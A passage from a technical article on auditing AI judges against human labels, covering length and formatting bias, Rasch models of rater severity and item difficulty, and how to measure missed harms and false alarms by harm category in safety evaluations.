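where each term is a difference in average scores. Human labels do not appear in this formula, so rating noise cannot bias it, and the evaluator can use thousands of unlabeled outputs. Each judge's general leniency cancels, and so does the quality of the outputs if the two judges' scores have the same slope. If one judge uses a narrower part of the scale, the evaluator should first put both on a common scale.

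Suppose judge 1 scores its own outputs 5 points higher than judge 2 does, and other outputs 1 point higher. The estimate is 5 − 1 = 4 points, but either judge 1 overrating itself or judge 2 underrating judge 1's outputs could produce it. The human labels can help distinguish these explanations. If, on average, judge 1 scores its own outputs 4 points above the human labels and matches them on the others, while judge 2 scores both sets 1 point below, the 4-point bias is judge 1's. If judge 1 instead averages 1 point above the human labels on both sets, while judge 2 averages 4 points below on judge 1's outputs and matches them on the others, the bias is judge 2's, and replacing judge 1 would make the comparison worse.

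## Does the error depend on length or style?

AI judges often give longer answers higher scores. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) compared answers to the same medical question from the same judge and found that doubling an answer's length went with a rank 1.31 places better. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found strong preferences for length in Gemma and Qwen judges, but almost none in Skywork, a model trained specifically to score responses. Neither result shows a bias by itself, because people may also prefer longer answers, which can contain more useful information. To find a bias, the evaluator has to compare the judge's scores with human labels on answers of the same length. Here are three invented judges:

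| | Pass rate, short answers | Pass rate, long answers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels | 50% | 70% | 20 points |
| Judge 1 | 56% | 76% | 20 points |
| Judge 2 | 50% | 80% | 30 points |
| Judge 3 | 55% | 65% | 10 points |

All three judges pass long answers more often than short ones. Judge 1's pass rate is 6 points too high at both lengths, so its error does not depend on length. Judge 2 gives long answers too much credit, and judge 3 gives them too little.

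### Testing the residual against length

With a labeled sample, the simplest test is a regression of the residual on length:

residual = constant + slope × log₂(length) + model effect

The slope is the change in the residual when length doubles, and a negative slope means the judge overvalues length. The model effect keeps a difference between a wordy model and a terse one from being counted as an effect of length. This works only if each model wrote answers of various lengths.

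*DeepRepoQA* (2026), a study of systems that answer questions about code, found a correlation of 0.18 (p = 0.006) between answer length and the gap between judge and human scores, so the judges were somewhat more lenient toward longer answers. But the gap did not change steadily with length. The judges scored answers of under 100 words 4.85 points lower than people did, answers of 100 to 300 words 1.16 points lower, and longer answers 3.06 points lower. The middle group contained only 15% of the answers and may be unusual by chance, but a straight line would miss a pattern like this, so an evaluator should also look at the mean residual in two or three length bands.

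Length can also affect how often a judge is wrong without consistently raising or lowering its scores. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) tested four judges on six datasets. Accuracy generally fell with length on three datasets, but on another it peaked in the second-shortest quarter.

Some studies instead measure length bias by accuracy. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) takes the judge's accuracy on pairs where the longer answer is preferred and subtracts its accuracy on pairs where the shorter one is. This measure can be positive even when the judge chooses long answers exactly as often as people do. Suppose people prefer the longer answer in 70 of 100 pairs, and the judge makes 10 mistakes in each direction. The judge also picks the longer answer 70 times, but its accuracy is 60/70 (86%) when the longer answer is better and 20/30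 (67%) when the shorter one is, so the measured bias is 19 points. The same difference between error rates and mean residuals can make a judge seem to favor a strong model.

### How Bridge works

Maia Polo and colleagues call their framework Bridge. It starts from a hidden quality score that determines how people are likely to rate a response. For pass/fail labels, the relation is

log-odds that people pass the response = human hidden score − cutpoint

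For ratings from 1 to 5, there are four cutpoints, one between each pair of neighboring grades. The judge has a hidden score too:

judge's hidden score = slope × human hidden score + sum of (coefficient × feature)

A negative coefficient for length means the judge gives longer responses less credit than people do, and a positive one means it gives them more.

The evaluator can't observe either hidden score but can work out the judge's score from the probabilities the judge assigns to each rating. For pass/fail verdicts, this score is the log-odds of a pass. When there are several grades, the evaluator searches for the scores and cutpoints that best reproduce the judge's probabilities. Maia Polo and colleagues read these probabilities directly from the output of the GPT judges. They had the other judges reason about and rate each response 50 times, then used the share of each rating as its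 probability.

Rearranging the second equation gives

human hidden score = (judge's hidden score − sum of (coefficient × feature)) / slope

The evaluator puts this expression into the first equation and fits it to the human labels to estimate the slope, the cutpoints and every coefficient. Suppose the slope is 1, the cutpoint is 0 and the coefficient for length is −0.5. The judge gives each of two responses a 73% chance of passing, so its hidden score for both is 1. If one response is a standard deviation longer than average and the other a standard deviation shorter, their human hidden scores are 1.5 and 0.5. The longer response would then have an 82% chance of passing with people, and the shorter one a 62% chance.

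Finally, each coefficient gets a z-test, and the Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure adjusts the p-values for the number of features.

### Results for length, creativity and bold text

Maia Polo and colleagues applied Bridge to six judges and two datasets. Four models each answered the same 695 BigGen Bench prompts, and people rated the 2,780 responses from 1 to 5. The Chatbot Arena data consisted of 5,000 comparisons in which a user chose between two responses or declared a tie. The researchers started with 47 features, such as word count, number of headers and sentiment, and merged those that were strongly correlated, which left 31 for BigGen Bench and 37 for Chatbot Arena.

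| Judge | Length, BigGen Bench | Length, Chatbot Arena | Creativity, Chatbot Arena | Bold text, Chatbot Arena |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | −0.83 | −2.05 | −1.27 | +0.74 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.39 | −0.54 | −0.32 | +0.25 |
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.43 | −1.02 | −0.64 | +0.50 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.78 | −1.61 | −1.10 | +0.77 |
| Selene 1 Mini | −0.44 | −1.17 | −0.78 | +0.66 |
| Prometheus 2 | −0.74 | −1.20 | −0.77 | +0.62 |

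Every coefficient in the table is significant at the 5% level after adjustment. In the model, all six judges give less credit than people do for length and creativity, and more for bold text. The length result appears in both datasets, but the creativity and bold text coefficients are not significant on BigGen Bench. The creativity feature may not match what people find creative, because it combines ratings of creativity and engagement by GPT-4o-mini, one of the six judges.

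Maia Polo and colleagues also split the Chatbot Arena questions into technical and non-technical ones. Only the non-technical group had significant coefficients after adjustment, which they take as a sign that judges and people differ mainly on subjective questions. But the length coefficients of the GPT judges were about the same in both groups (−0.60 and −0.55 for GPT-4.1, for example). They acknowledge that the split left fewer comparisons in each group, and a significant result in only one group does not show that the groups differ.

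### Thousands of labels for the tests, dozens for recalibration

These tests need far more labels than most evaluators have. Maia Polo and colleagues repeated the analysis on a random tenth of the data, about 280 rated responses from BigGen Bench and 500 comparisons from Chatbot Arena. They found only 14% of the effects that had been significant in the full BigGen Bench data and 8% of those in Chatbot Arena. With half the data, they found 60% and 46%. For this check, they used a lenient 10% significance threshold and did not correct for multiple tests.

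Bridge also reports an experiment with 20 to 320 labels, which left out all the features and used the labels only to recalibrate the judge's probabilities. The recalibrated probabilities predicted human ratings better than the raw ones on both datasets. For a five-grade scale, this version estimates only five numbers (the slope and four cutpoints), compared with 36 when it includes the 31 features. An evaluator with 200 labels can recalibrate a judge this way, but should test only one or two features, chosen in advance.

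### Length-controlled AlpacaEval and the opposite assumption

The finding that judges undervalue length contradicts the reasoning behind a widely used correction. AlpacaEval is a benchmark in which GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a baseline model, also GPT-4 Turbo. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) showed that length easily changes the result. (This Dubois is not the one who led *Skewed Score*.) The baseline model's win rate against its own standard answers was 22.9% when they told it to be concise and 64.3% when they told it to give as much detail as possible.

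Their correction fits a regression to the judge's preferences:

log-odds of a win = model effect + length coefficient × tanh(length difference / its standard deviation) + instruction effect

The tanh function levels off, so a very large difference in length counts for little more than a moderate one. The researchers then set the length term to zero and recalculated the win rate, as if both models had written answers of the same length. This narrowed the baseline model's win-rate range to 41.9–51.6%. Across 38 models, it also raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, where people vote, from 0.94 to 0.98, although the evidence for an improvement was inconclusive (p = 0.07).

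The regression uses no human labels, so it removes the judge's entire preference for length, including any part that people share. For the three invented judges above, it would remove gaps of 20, 30 and 10 points, when it should remove 0, 10 and −10. Dubois and colleagues knew that people had a similar preference for length in the original data, but they worried that developers could exploit the judge's preference in ways that would probably not work on people.

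### Single responses and whole systems

Maia Polo and colleagues think the conflict arises mainly because Bridge compares judges and people on single responses, while the correlation with Chatbot Arena is based on the average scores of whole systems. They also applied Bridge to GPT-4 Turbo, AlpacaEval's own judge, and again found negative length coefficients (−0.49 on BigGen Bench and −0.90 on Chatbot Arena).

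Both results could be correct. People may prefer longer answers because they usually cover more. But if some developers train their models to write at length in order to win on AlpacaEval, a system's average answer length is a poor guide to its quality, and removing the effect of length improves the ranking. The leaderboard is consistent with this explanation. After the correction, the largest drops in rank were among open models fine-tuned on preference data, while proprietary models, which often write shorter answers, moved up.

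Another possible explanation is random error in the judge's scores, which, as noted earlier, can give a nonzero coefficient to any feature correlated with quality. Suppose longer responses are better on average, and the judge's score equals true quality plus noise that has nothing to do with length. With all scores measured from their averages,

expected human score = r × judge's score + (1 − r) × b × length

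where b is the gain in quality per standard deviation of length, and r is the share of the variance in the judge's scores, among responses of equal length, that comes from quality. If r is 0.6 and b is 0.5, length gets a weight of 0.2 in predicting the human score. Bridge would turn this into a coefficient of −0.2 / 0.6, or −0.33, even though the judge treats length correctly. The plain residual would show no relation to length at all.

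Such noise would produce the pattern in Bridge's coefficients. The coefficients are largest for GPT-4.1 nano and Llama 3.1 8B, two small models, and smallest for GPT-4.1. For all six judges, the length coefficient in Chatbot Arena is about 1.5 to 1.7 times the creativity coefficient. Maia Polo and colleagues suggest that the judges share biases because their training was similar. But all six regressions use the same human labels, so they would also share a pattern if the judges' scores were noisy and the features filled in for the missing information about quality. Bold text fits this explanation less well, because noise alone would give it a positive coefficient only if people preferred less bold text in otherwise similar responses.

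### Later evidence from human comparisons

*PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite of Bridge. It collected human preferences on 2,205 pairs of responses in seven languages, and ten of twelve judges chose the longer response more often than people did. GPT-4o-mini's rate was 11.3 points above the human rate, although Bridge had reported negative length coefficients for the same judge on both datasets.

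Noise in the judge's verdicts cannot easily explain this result. A judge that chooses at random picks the longer response half the time, so if people pick it more often than that, noise makes a judge seem to undervalue length. The two exceptions, Qwen2.5-7B and Phi-4-mini, chose the longer response about 2 percentage points less often than people did, and both were among the three judges that agreed least with people.

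The two studies also used different kinds of raters. Mikhailov and colleagues used trained annotators, who spent an average of 12 minutes on each pair, checked facts where necessary and wrote a reason for every preference. Chatbot Arena users vote on answers to their own questions. Careful annotators may give less credit for length, so the same judge could overvalue length by their standard and undervalue it by that of casual users. Assuming the direction of a length bias from a published study is therefore risky, and the evaluator should measure it against the raters whose opinions the scores are meant to predict.

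### Experiments that change length or format

All these comparisons use responses as models wrote them. Longer responses also differ in content, layout and authorship, and a regression can adjust only for what the evaluator measured. In the original comparisons in *JudgmentBench* (2026), an extreme case, the longer output was also the better one 99.3% of the time, so no regression could have separated length from quality.

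An experiment by Maia Polo and colleagues shows how a regression can identify the wrong feature. They instructed GPT-4o-mini to give lower scores to responses with a certain kind of formatting, and used the same model's ordinary ratings in place of human labels. When the instruction was to penalize headers, the coefficient for headers was −1.0 with a standard error of 0.7, which is not significant, while the coefficient for lists was −3.1 with a standard error of 0.4. An evaluator who saw only these coefficients would have concluded that the judge penalized lists. Either the judge did penalize lists as well as headers, or the regression assigned part of the penalty for headers to lists because the two often appear together.

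An editing experiment avoids this ambiguity by changing one feature and leaving the rest of the response as it was. To test bold text, for instance, a program can remove the bold markup from each response without altering a word. The judge scores both versions, people rate both versions, and the evaluator calculates

excess effect = (judge's score with bold − judge's score without) − (human score with bold − human score without)

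Both versions have the same content, so the quality of the content cancels out. The judge's half of the formula needs no human labels, so the evaluator can measure it precisely on thousands of responses and use the labels for a smaller set of pairs. If formatting should not count under the grading instructions, even the human half is unnecessary, because the judge breaks those instructions whenever bold text changes its grade.

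Length is harder to edit, because adding or removing words usually changes the content. When Dubois and colleagues asked for concise answers, the model may have left out things readers wanted, so part of the fall to 22.9% could be deserved. *JudgmentBench* tried to separate length from quality by creating longer outputs and collecting 300 judgments from 12 of the original annotators, who compared them with the excellent ones. It warns that generating an output to a target word count may also change its quality. Padding an answer with repetition keeps the information constant but shows only how the judge reacts to padding, whereas real long answers often add explanation.

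*Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that length control works only if every model has produced both long and short responses, and that AlpacaEval does not check this. If a model always writes long answers, its length-controlled score is a guess about short answers it never wrote. The paper suggests prompting such a model for answers of other lengths, which doesn't require editing any responses.

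### Length as an input to calibration

A calibration function can learn from human labels whether the judge overvalues length, so an evaluator who has labels does not need to decide this in advance. Landesberg and Narayan tested such a function in an experiment with five systems. They first fit a smooth curve that predicts the reference score from the judge's score and the response's length. They then rank the responses by this prediction and fit a function that never decreases as the rank rises. A long and a short response with the same judge score can therefore get different calibrated scores.

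| | Judge's score only | Judge's score and length |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of systems in the right order | 91.8% | 94.4% |
| Typical error in a system's score (0 to 1 scale) | 0.0223 | 0.0256 |

Adding length improved the ranking slightly but made the scores slightly less accurate. The ranking row includes the deliberately unhelpful system, while the typical error row leaves it out. The five systems form only ten pairs, and one pair is the base system and its clone, which differ only by chance. The figures are averages over many runs, with reference scores for 5% to 100% of the prompts, so they don't show how much length helps at any one sample size.

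Landesberg and Narayan attribute the better ranking to judges' tendency to favor long responses regardless of quality. But their reference scores came from GPT-5, so the function learned how GPT-4.1 nano's scores differ from GPT-5's depending on response length. If both models overrate long responses equally compared with people, the function doesn't correct that error. Fitting it to human labels instead would correct the error, and a simple term for length adds only one parameter to estimate.

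## Does the error depend on item difficulty or harm category?

Evaluators can measure a response's length directly, but they have to estimate how difficult it is to grade. A careless estimate can create the pattern they are testing for. The harm category of a prompt is usually known in advance, but most categories contain so few harmful outputs that a small labeled sample shows little about how often the judge misses them.

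### Four stand-ins for difficulty

A prompt can be hard to answer, or a response can be hard to grade. A difficult math problem with a known solution is easy to grade, while an easy request for a poem is not. The common measures of difficulty capture different mixtures of the two:

| Measure | What it captures | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Share of models that fail the prompt | How hard the prompt is to answer | Changes the mean residual even if error rates are constant |
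| Disagreement among human raters | How unclear the right grade is | The human labels are also least reliable on these items |
| Disagreement among several judges | How differently AI models grade the item | Misses errors that the judges share |
| The judge's own confidence | How sure the judge is | Confident mistakes count as easy items |

As the first section showed, a judge with constant error rates tends to be too generous where few outputs are good and too harsh where most are. Its mean residual therefore changes with the failure rate, even if it grades hard and easy prompts equally well. An evaluator who uses the failure rate to measure difficulty should compare error rates as well as mean residuals.

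Disagreement among raters makes a judge look worse on hard items even if it is no worse on them. A judge that always gives the majority verdict would match a single human label 95% of the time on items where 95% of people agree, but only 60% of the time on items where 60% agree. Its apparent error rate would rise from 5% to 40% because the labels are noisier.

Disagreement among judges can be measured without human labels, but it doesn't show which judge is wrong. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026), a safety test for models that answer using retrieved documents, compared three safety judges. The judges flagged similar shares of responses overall (14%, 17% and 20%), but their pairwise kappas were only 0.47 to 0.66, and each was more sensitive to certain subcategories of harm. Judges can also agree on a wrong verdict, as the two judges in the study by Ye and colleagues often did.

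The judge's confidence is the easiest measure to obtain but probably the weakest, since Landesberg found that a judge's scores revealed little about where its errors were.

### How a definition of "hard" can produce the result

The judge's mistakes should never define which items are hard. Suppose a judge mislabels 20% of responses at random, and an evaluator calls a prompt hard if the judge got at least one of its four responses wrong. Under this definition, 59% of prompts are hard, and the judge's error rate is 34% on them and zero on the rest, even though difficulty had no effect. If the evaluator instead uses two of each prompt's responses to classify it and the other two to test the judge, the error rate is 20% in both groups.

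Subtler versions use the judge's scores or the human labels instead of the mistakes. Here is a judge that mislabels 10% of good outputs and 10% of bad ones at random, on a set where half the outputs are good:

| Outputs called "hard" | Mean residual, hard | Mean residual, easy |
|---|---|---|
| Those the judge fails | +10 points | −10 points |
| Those people reject | −10 points | +10 points |
| Those with a long prompt | 0 | 0 |

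The first definition makes the judge look too harsh on hard items, and the second makes it look too generous. Both patterns arise because the same verdict determines an item's group and enters its residual. A difficulty measure avoids this problem if it comes from other responses and other judges, or from properties of the prompt that the evaluator recorded before grading.

A benchmark can be circular if its items and labels depend on model judgments. *AICompanionBench* (Ren, Ebrahimi and Ma, 2026) tested 20 judges on 2,123 conversations between people and Replika, a companion chatbot. Six models first screened 43,851 conversations, and the human annotator saw only those that at least four of the six labeled unsafe. The annotator's first labels had a kappa of 0.59 with the combined vote of all 20 judges. The annotator then revised the labels while looking at the judges' predictions.

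The benchmark therefore omits harm that most of the screening models missed, and its final labels are not independent of the judges under test. Ren and colleagues report that judges were weak at recognizing manipulation and often flagged harmless conversations. The weakness on manipulation is credible, since the procedure made the judges look better than they were. The false alarms are partly a product of the screening, because every harmless conversation in the set had already been flagged by most of the screening models.

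### The many-facet Rasch model

Educational testing has a more principled way to separate difficulty from quality. The Rasch model describes the chance that a student answers a question correctly:

log-odds of a correct answer = student's ability − question's difficulty

The many-facet version adds the people or models who do the grading. For ratings from 1 to 5, it compares each grade c with the next one up:

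log-odds of grade c + 1 rather than c = quality of the output − severity of the rater − severity of the dimension − threshold between c and c + 1

A severe rater gives low grades to everything. High grades are rare on a severe dimension, as they might be for accuracy compared with fluency. The thresholds let some steps on the scale be harder to reach than others. A program estimates all these numbers together, which requires several raters to grade the same outputs. Otherwise, a low grade could mean either a poor output or a severe rater.

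Suppose an output has a quality of 1, the dimension has a severity of 0, and the four thresholds are −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5. For a rater with a severity of 0.5, the log-odds of the four steps are 2, 1, 0 and −1. This gives the five grades probabilities of 2%, 13%, 36%, 36% and 13%, so the expected grade is about 3.5. For a stricter rater with a severity of 1.5, the expected grade is about 2.5. If both raters give the output a 2, that grade is about 1.5 below the first rater's expected grade but only about 0.5 below the second's.

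These differences between actual and expected grades are the model residuals, which are distinct from the human-minus-judge residuals in earlier sections. If an output's model residuals are large for many raters, something about the output makes its grades hard to predict from its quality and the raters' severity.

*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) shows why severity needs a separate term. Twelve judges graded 977 Brazilian practice essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Their correlations with human scores were all between 0.47 and 0.56, but the harshest and most lenient judges were 219 points apart. The human scores came from essay-correction websites that did not identify their raters, so it is uncertain how far any judge is from a trained human standard, but the gap between the judges doesn't depend on those scores. On a set of English essays, the judges differed by 15% to 33% of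 the score range, while two trained people differed by about 1%.

### Do people and judges find the same items hard?

*Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (Cong, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) used the leftovers to answer this question. The data came from SummEval, which contains 1,600 summaries of 100 news articles, written by 16 systems. Three experts and five crowd workers had rated every summary from 1 to 5 on coherence, consistency with the article, fluency and relevance. Seventeen open-weight models, with 0.8 to 14 billion parameters, then rated the same summaries on the same criteria.

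They fitted one Rasch model to the human ratings and another to the judges' ratings. For each summary on each dimension, they averaged the absolute residuals across the raters in each group and called the result residual hardness. This gave 6,400 pairs of human and judge values.

| Rank correlation between people and judges | Quality | Residual hardness |
|---|---|---|
| All raters, all judges | 0.371 | 0.089 |
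| All raters, judges with at least 7 billion parameters | 0.408 | 0.039 |
| Experts only, judges with at least 7 billion parameters | 0.688 | 0.092 |

Expert raters and larger judges largely agreed about which summaries were good, but they had almost nothing in common in which ratings were hard to predict.

Whether a rating task was harder for AI judges or for people depended on the dimension being rated. Cong and colleagues called a task hard if its hardness was above the median for its group. By this standard, checking consistency was hard for the judges in 74.7% of cases and for people in 50.8%, while rating coherence was hard for the judges in 34.8% and for people in 57.3%. Judges and people differed little on relevance and fluency. The consistency gap of 24 points fell to 18 when the researchers left out raters whose scores fitted the model badly, and it was 26 points when they compared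 experts with larger judges. Cong and colleagues suggest that checking a summary's claims against its source is particularly hard for AI judges.

The low hardness correlation somewhat overstates the difference between people and judges, because an average of eight or 17 absolute residuals is noisy. If hardness values from repeated panels of raters correlated at only 0.3 for people and 0.5 for judges, the correlation between people and judges would be about 0.39 even if they agreed perfectly about difficulty. Cong and colleagues report high reliability for the quality estimates (0.86 for people and 0.95 for judges), but that does not make the hardness values reliable.

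Residual hardness also differs from judge error. If all 17 judges overrate a summary on every dimension, the model estimates that the summary's quality is high, and the residuals stay small. The model also assigns each summary a single quality for all four dimensions, so a fluent summary with false claims produces large residuals on consistency even if every judge correctly gives it a low consistency score. Cong and colleagues correlated hardness with a weighted measure of agreement within each group. The correlations were between −0.83 and −0.87 for people, but only between −0.37 and −0.62 for judges, so a large part of the judges' hardness reflects something other than disagreement among them.

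They also tried to predict which tasks would be easy for people but hard for judges. These tasks made up 23% of the total. The prediction used the words of the article and summary, simple counts such as length and number of digits, and the type of system that wrote the summary. Given one task from this group and one from outside it, the prediction ranked them correctly 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It did worse on articles not used to fit it. A ranking this weak could help an evaluator choose some items to label, but it cannot replace the labels.

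Few evaluators could repeat the study on their own human labels, because it used eight human ratings per summary on each dimension. A more realistic plan is to measure difficulty on unlabeled outputs with a panel of judges that excludes the audited one, then use the human labels to test whether the audited judge's residual or error rates change with difficulty.

### Nine models as raters of hate speech

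Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, used the Rasch model to compare AI models directly with people. The models rated social media comments written by people, but the method would be the same for AI outputs. The comments came from the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, in which 11,143 people rated 50,070 comments using ten survey questions, ranging from whether a comment is respectful to whether it calls for genocide.

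Sachdeva and Boudol first fitted the model to the human ratings alone, which gave every comment a hatefulness score and every survey question a difficulty. They then held these values fixed and estimated only the severity and thresholds of nine AI models. This step, called anchoring, puts the AI models on a scale defined by the human ratings. In their equation, a rater with higher severity is less ready to call a comment hateful.

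All nine models flagged comments more readily than the median person. On a set of 70 comments, each with more than 200 human annotations, severity ranged from −0.18 for GPT-5.4 to −1.27 for Llama 3.3 70B. Compared with a rater at zero, the odds of choosing the next more hateful answer were 1.2 times as high for GPT-5.4 and 3.6 times as high for Llama 3.3 70B. Across a larger group of 33 models, those with higher scores on a general capability index tended to flag less readily (correlation 0.52).

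The gap between models and people varied by question. Sachdeva and Boudol added a term for each combination of model and question, and 30 of the 90 terms were significant. All nine models were especially likely to call a comment hate speech. On dehumanization, violence and genocide, they were generally less likely to agree than their overall severity predicted. Correcting only for each model's average severity would therefore leave errors in opposite directions on different questions. One comment described violence against disabled people, and about 88% of both people and models called it violent. But 75% of people also considered it genocidal, compared with one of the nine models (11%). Sachdeva and Boudol think that the models read the questions about extreme content more literally than people do.

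On a working scale, each step toward "strongly agree" should require a more hateful comment than the step before. When Sachdeva and Boudol fitted a statistical model to the AI ratings alone, they also found that the thresholds between answers were out of order for dehumanization, violence and genocide. The nine AI models still agreed well with one another about violence (Krippendorff's alpha 0.76), so high agreement did not show that they were using the five answers as intended.

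### Differential rater functioning by targeted group

To find out whether the models treated comments about some groups differently, Sachdeva and Boudol tested for differential rater functioning, which means that a rater's severity changes with some feature of the item. They used 5,990 comments for which at least 75% of the human raters agreed on a single targeted group, and fitted

log-odds of the next more hateful answer = comment's hatefulness − question's difficulty − model's severity − threshold − adjustment for this model and targeted group

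A positive adjustment means the model is less likely to flag comments about that group than its general severity predicts, and a negative one means it is more likely to. Estimating these adjustments is the Rasch version of testing whether judge error differs between groups.

Of the 126 adjustments, one for each pairing of nine models and 14 groups, 82 were significant. All nine models were quicker than expected to flag comments about Muslims, and most were quicker to flag comments about Jewish people. The models were generally slower to flag comments about gay people. For comments about Black people, the more capable models were generally slower and the less capable ones were quicker. Llama 3.3 70B and Grok 4.1 had the most significant adjustments.

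At a 10% threshold, chance alone would produce about 13 significant results out of 126, so some of these differences are almost certainly real. But the count of 82 is probably too high. The tests have up to 7,959 degrees of freedom, more than the number of comments, so they must treat a model's ten answers about one comment as independent observations. If the residuals for those ten answers have a correlation of 0.3, the true variance of an adjustment is about 3.7 times the calculated variance, and a z-score of 2.0 falls to about 1.0.

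The adjustments also depend on the human anchor. If people underrate the hatefulness of comments about Muslims, a model that rates those comments correctly will appear too likely to flag them. In earlier work, Sachdeva and others found that raters respond differently to comments about groups they identify with, so the mix of raters can affect the anchor. The differences may also depend on the prompt. Reversing the order of the survey questions made four of the nine models significantly less likely to flag comments. The largest shift, for GPT-OSS 120B, divided the odds of choosing the next more hateful answer by 1.84, which is a larger change than many of the differences between models.

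### Few harmful outputs, even fewer per category

The hate speech corpus contains thousands of hateful comments, while a typical safety evaluation contains few harmful outputs. If an evaluator draws 400 outputs at random and 3% are harmful, the sample contains 12 harmful outputs. If the judge detects nine of them, its estimated sensitivity is 75%, with an exact 95% confidence interval from about 43% to 95%. The judge could therefore be missing anywhere from about 5% to 57% of harmful outputs.

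If the 12 harmful outputs are spread over six categories of harm, each category has about two. If the judge catches both, the interval for its sensitivity in that category runs from 16% to 100%. If it catches one, the interval runs from 1% to 99%. Even when the categories are equally common, there is a 56% chance that at least one has no harmful outputs in the sample. Exact tests keep the intervals valid but can't make them narrower. The evaluator needs more harmful outputs, usually obtained by oversampling flagged items and weighting the results.

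False alarms are much easier to measure because the same sample contains 388 harmless outputs. If the judge wrongly flags 12 of them, the false-alarm rate is 3%, with an interval of roughly 2% to 5%. Each category still has about 65 harmless outputs.

Published validations often have few human labels per category. In *MHSafeEval* (2026), a test of AI counselors, two experts checked the judge on 100 dialogues that covered seven categories of harm and four roles a counselor can play in causing it. The judge found 91.5% to 95.2% of the harmful dialogues, depending on which expert's labels were the reference. But the sample averages only 14 dialogues per category and fewer than four per combination of category and role, so the overall figure could hide a category in which the judge misses half the harmful dialogues. *IndicSafe* (2026), which tested models in South Asian languages, has a larger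 sample of 3,000 human-labeled outputs, balanced across categories, languages and models. It reports an average kappa of 0.64 across categories, but kappa combines misses and false alarms, so it does not show whether the judge is too strict or too lenient.

### Missed harms and false alarms need separate tests

Missed harms and false alarms cancel in the mean residual, so a judge can get the overall harm rate right while missing many harmful outputs. Overall accuracy is also a poor measure of misses when 97% of outputs are harmless, because a judge that flags nothing is 97% accurate.

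Judges with similar agreement rates can make opposite kinds of errors. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), GPT-4o-mini agreed with human labels on 93% of 200 responses, and 13 of its 14 errors were missed harms. In *SARSteer* (2025), a judge of audio models' responses agreed with people on 90.8% of 500, but 43 of its 46 errors were false alarms. Annotators in the second study found that the judge flagged safe responses because of their topic.

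Both papers argue that their judge's error makes their own safety method look less effective than it is. This follows if the judge has the same error rates on every method's responses, but neither overall count can establish that. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, 13 of the 100 responses that the judge had called safe were harmful. If the same share held for a model with 10% of its responses flagged, its true harm rate would be about 22%, more than twice the reported one, yet the paper describes its harm rates as mild underestimates.

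The direction of the errors can also vary between judges on the same task. In *UDHRBench* (2026), which tests whether models respect human rights, Grok, Gemini and Fanar had more missed violations than false alarms, while ChatGPT had more false alarms. Fanar's misses outnumbered its false alarms by about 20 to 1 under one prompt and 5 to 1 when the prompt included examples. Fanar also refused to judge some responses, and a disproportionate share of these were violations. Dropping refusals would remove many of the few harmful items in the sample, so evaluators should report refusals as a separate outcome.

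*Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026) found that when GPT-5 mini judged hate speech, most of its errors were false alarms. On the original dataset, it labeled 748 harmless texts as hate speech and 270 hateful ones as harmless. On a newer dataset, the counts were 58 and 19, nearly the same ratio.

Some designers deliberately bias the judge toward classifying responses as unsafe. *AILuminate* (2025), a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, combines several evaluator models to minimize how often unsafe responses are classified as safe, because modern models rarely produce unsafe responses and the evaluator must not miss them. The resulting false alarms mainly distort the measured harm rate in categories where harm is rare. For a judge with a sensitivity of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, the measured harm rate is 22% when the true rate is 20%, but 5.9% when the true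 rate is 1%.

### One judge's errors in four harm categories

The most detailed evidence by category comes from Microsoft. Hu, Wei and Atluri (2026), in *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk*, collected 1,250 prompts and the responses of GPT-4 and GPT-5.1. Annotators rated each prompt and each response for four kinds of harm, on a scale from safe to high severity. GPT-5 then graded the same texts using Microsoft's published definitions. The counts below treat any severity above safe as harmful:

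| Category | Harmful responses | Missed | Sensitivity | False alarms | Harm rate, people | Harm rate, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 37 | 19 | 49% | 49 | 3.0% | 5.4% |
| Sexual | 58 | 34 | 41% | 23 | 4.6% | 3.8% |
| Violence | 33 | 12 | 64% | 118 | 2.6% | 11.1% |
| Self-harm | 18 | 11 | 39% | 43 | 1.4% | 4.0% |

Sexual content was the most common harm in the responses according to the human labels, but the least common according to the judge, which found violence almost three times as often. A developer who used the judge's scores to decide which category to work on would have started with the wrong one.

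The false-alarm rate clearly differs between categories, from 1.9% for sexual content to 9.7% for violence (chi-squared = 91 on three degrees of freedom). The test is approximate because the same responses appear in all four categories. Sensitivity ranges from 39% to 64%, but the same test gives 4.9 (p = 0.18), and the self-harm figure is based on only 18 responses, with an interval from 17% to 64%. Even 1,250 labeled responses are therefore not enough to show whether this judge is worse at catching some harms than others. A single test on the residuals would have shown a difference between categories, but not that the firm evidence for it is in the false alarms.

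To look for causes, Hu and colleagues also had two AI models sort the 329 errors into types, with a third settling disagreements. Of the 233 false alarms, 143 were safe texts that mentioned something related to harm, such as a refusal or advice on getting help in a crisis. Of the 76 misses, 63 were harmful responses with an educational, fictional or similar framing. The sorting shows what the errors have in common but not why they happened.

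The judge caught 92% of the harmful labels in the prompts but only 48% in the responses. An evaluator who had validated it on prompts would have greatly overestimated its ability to grade responses. Some of the misses are probably close calls, since about two thirds of the harmful responses had the lowest severity above safe. Annotators wrote the prompts to cover all categories and severity levels, so the harm rates do not show how common harm is in ordinary use.

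### Partial pooling

When a category has few labels, the evaluator can estimate its error from those labels alone, which is noisy, or use the overall average, which ignores any difference between categories. Partial pooling is a compromise that weights the two according to how much information the category contains:

pooled estimate = overall mean + w × (category mean − overall mean)

w = variance between categories / (variance between categories + sampling variance of the category mean)

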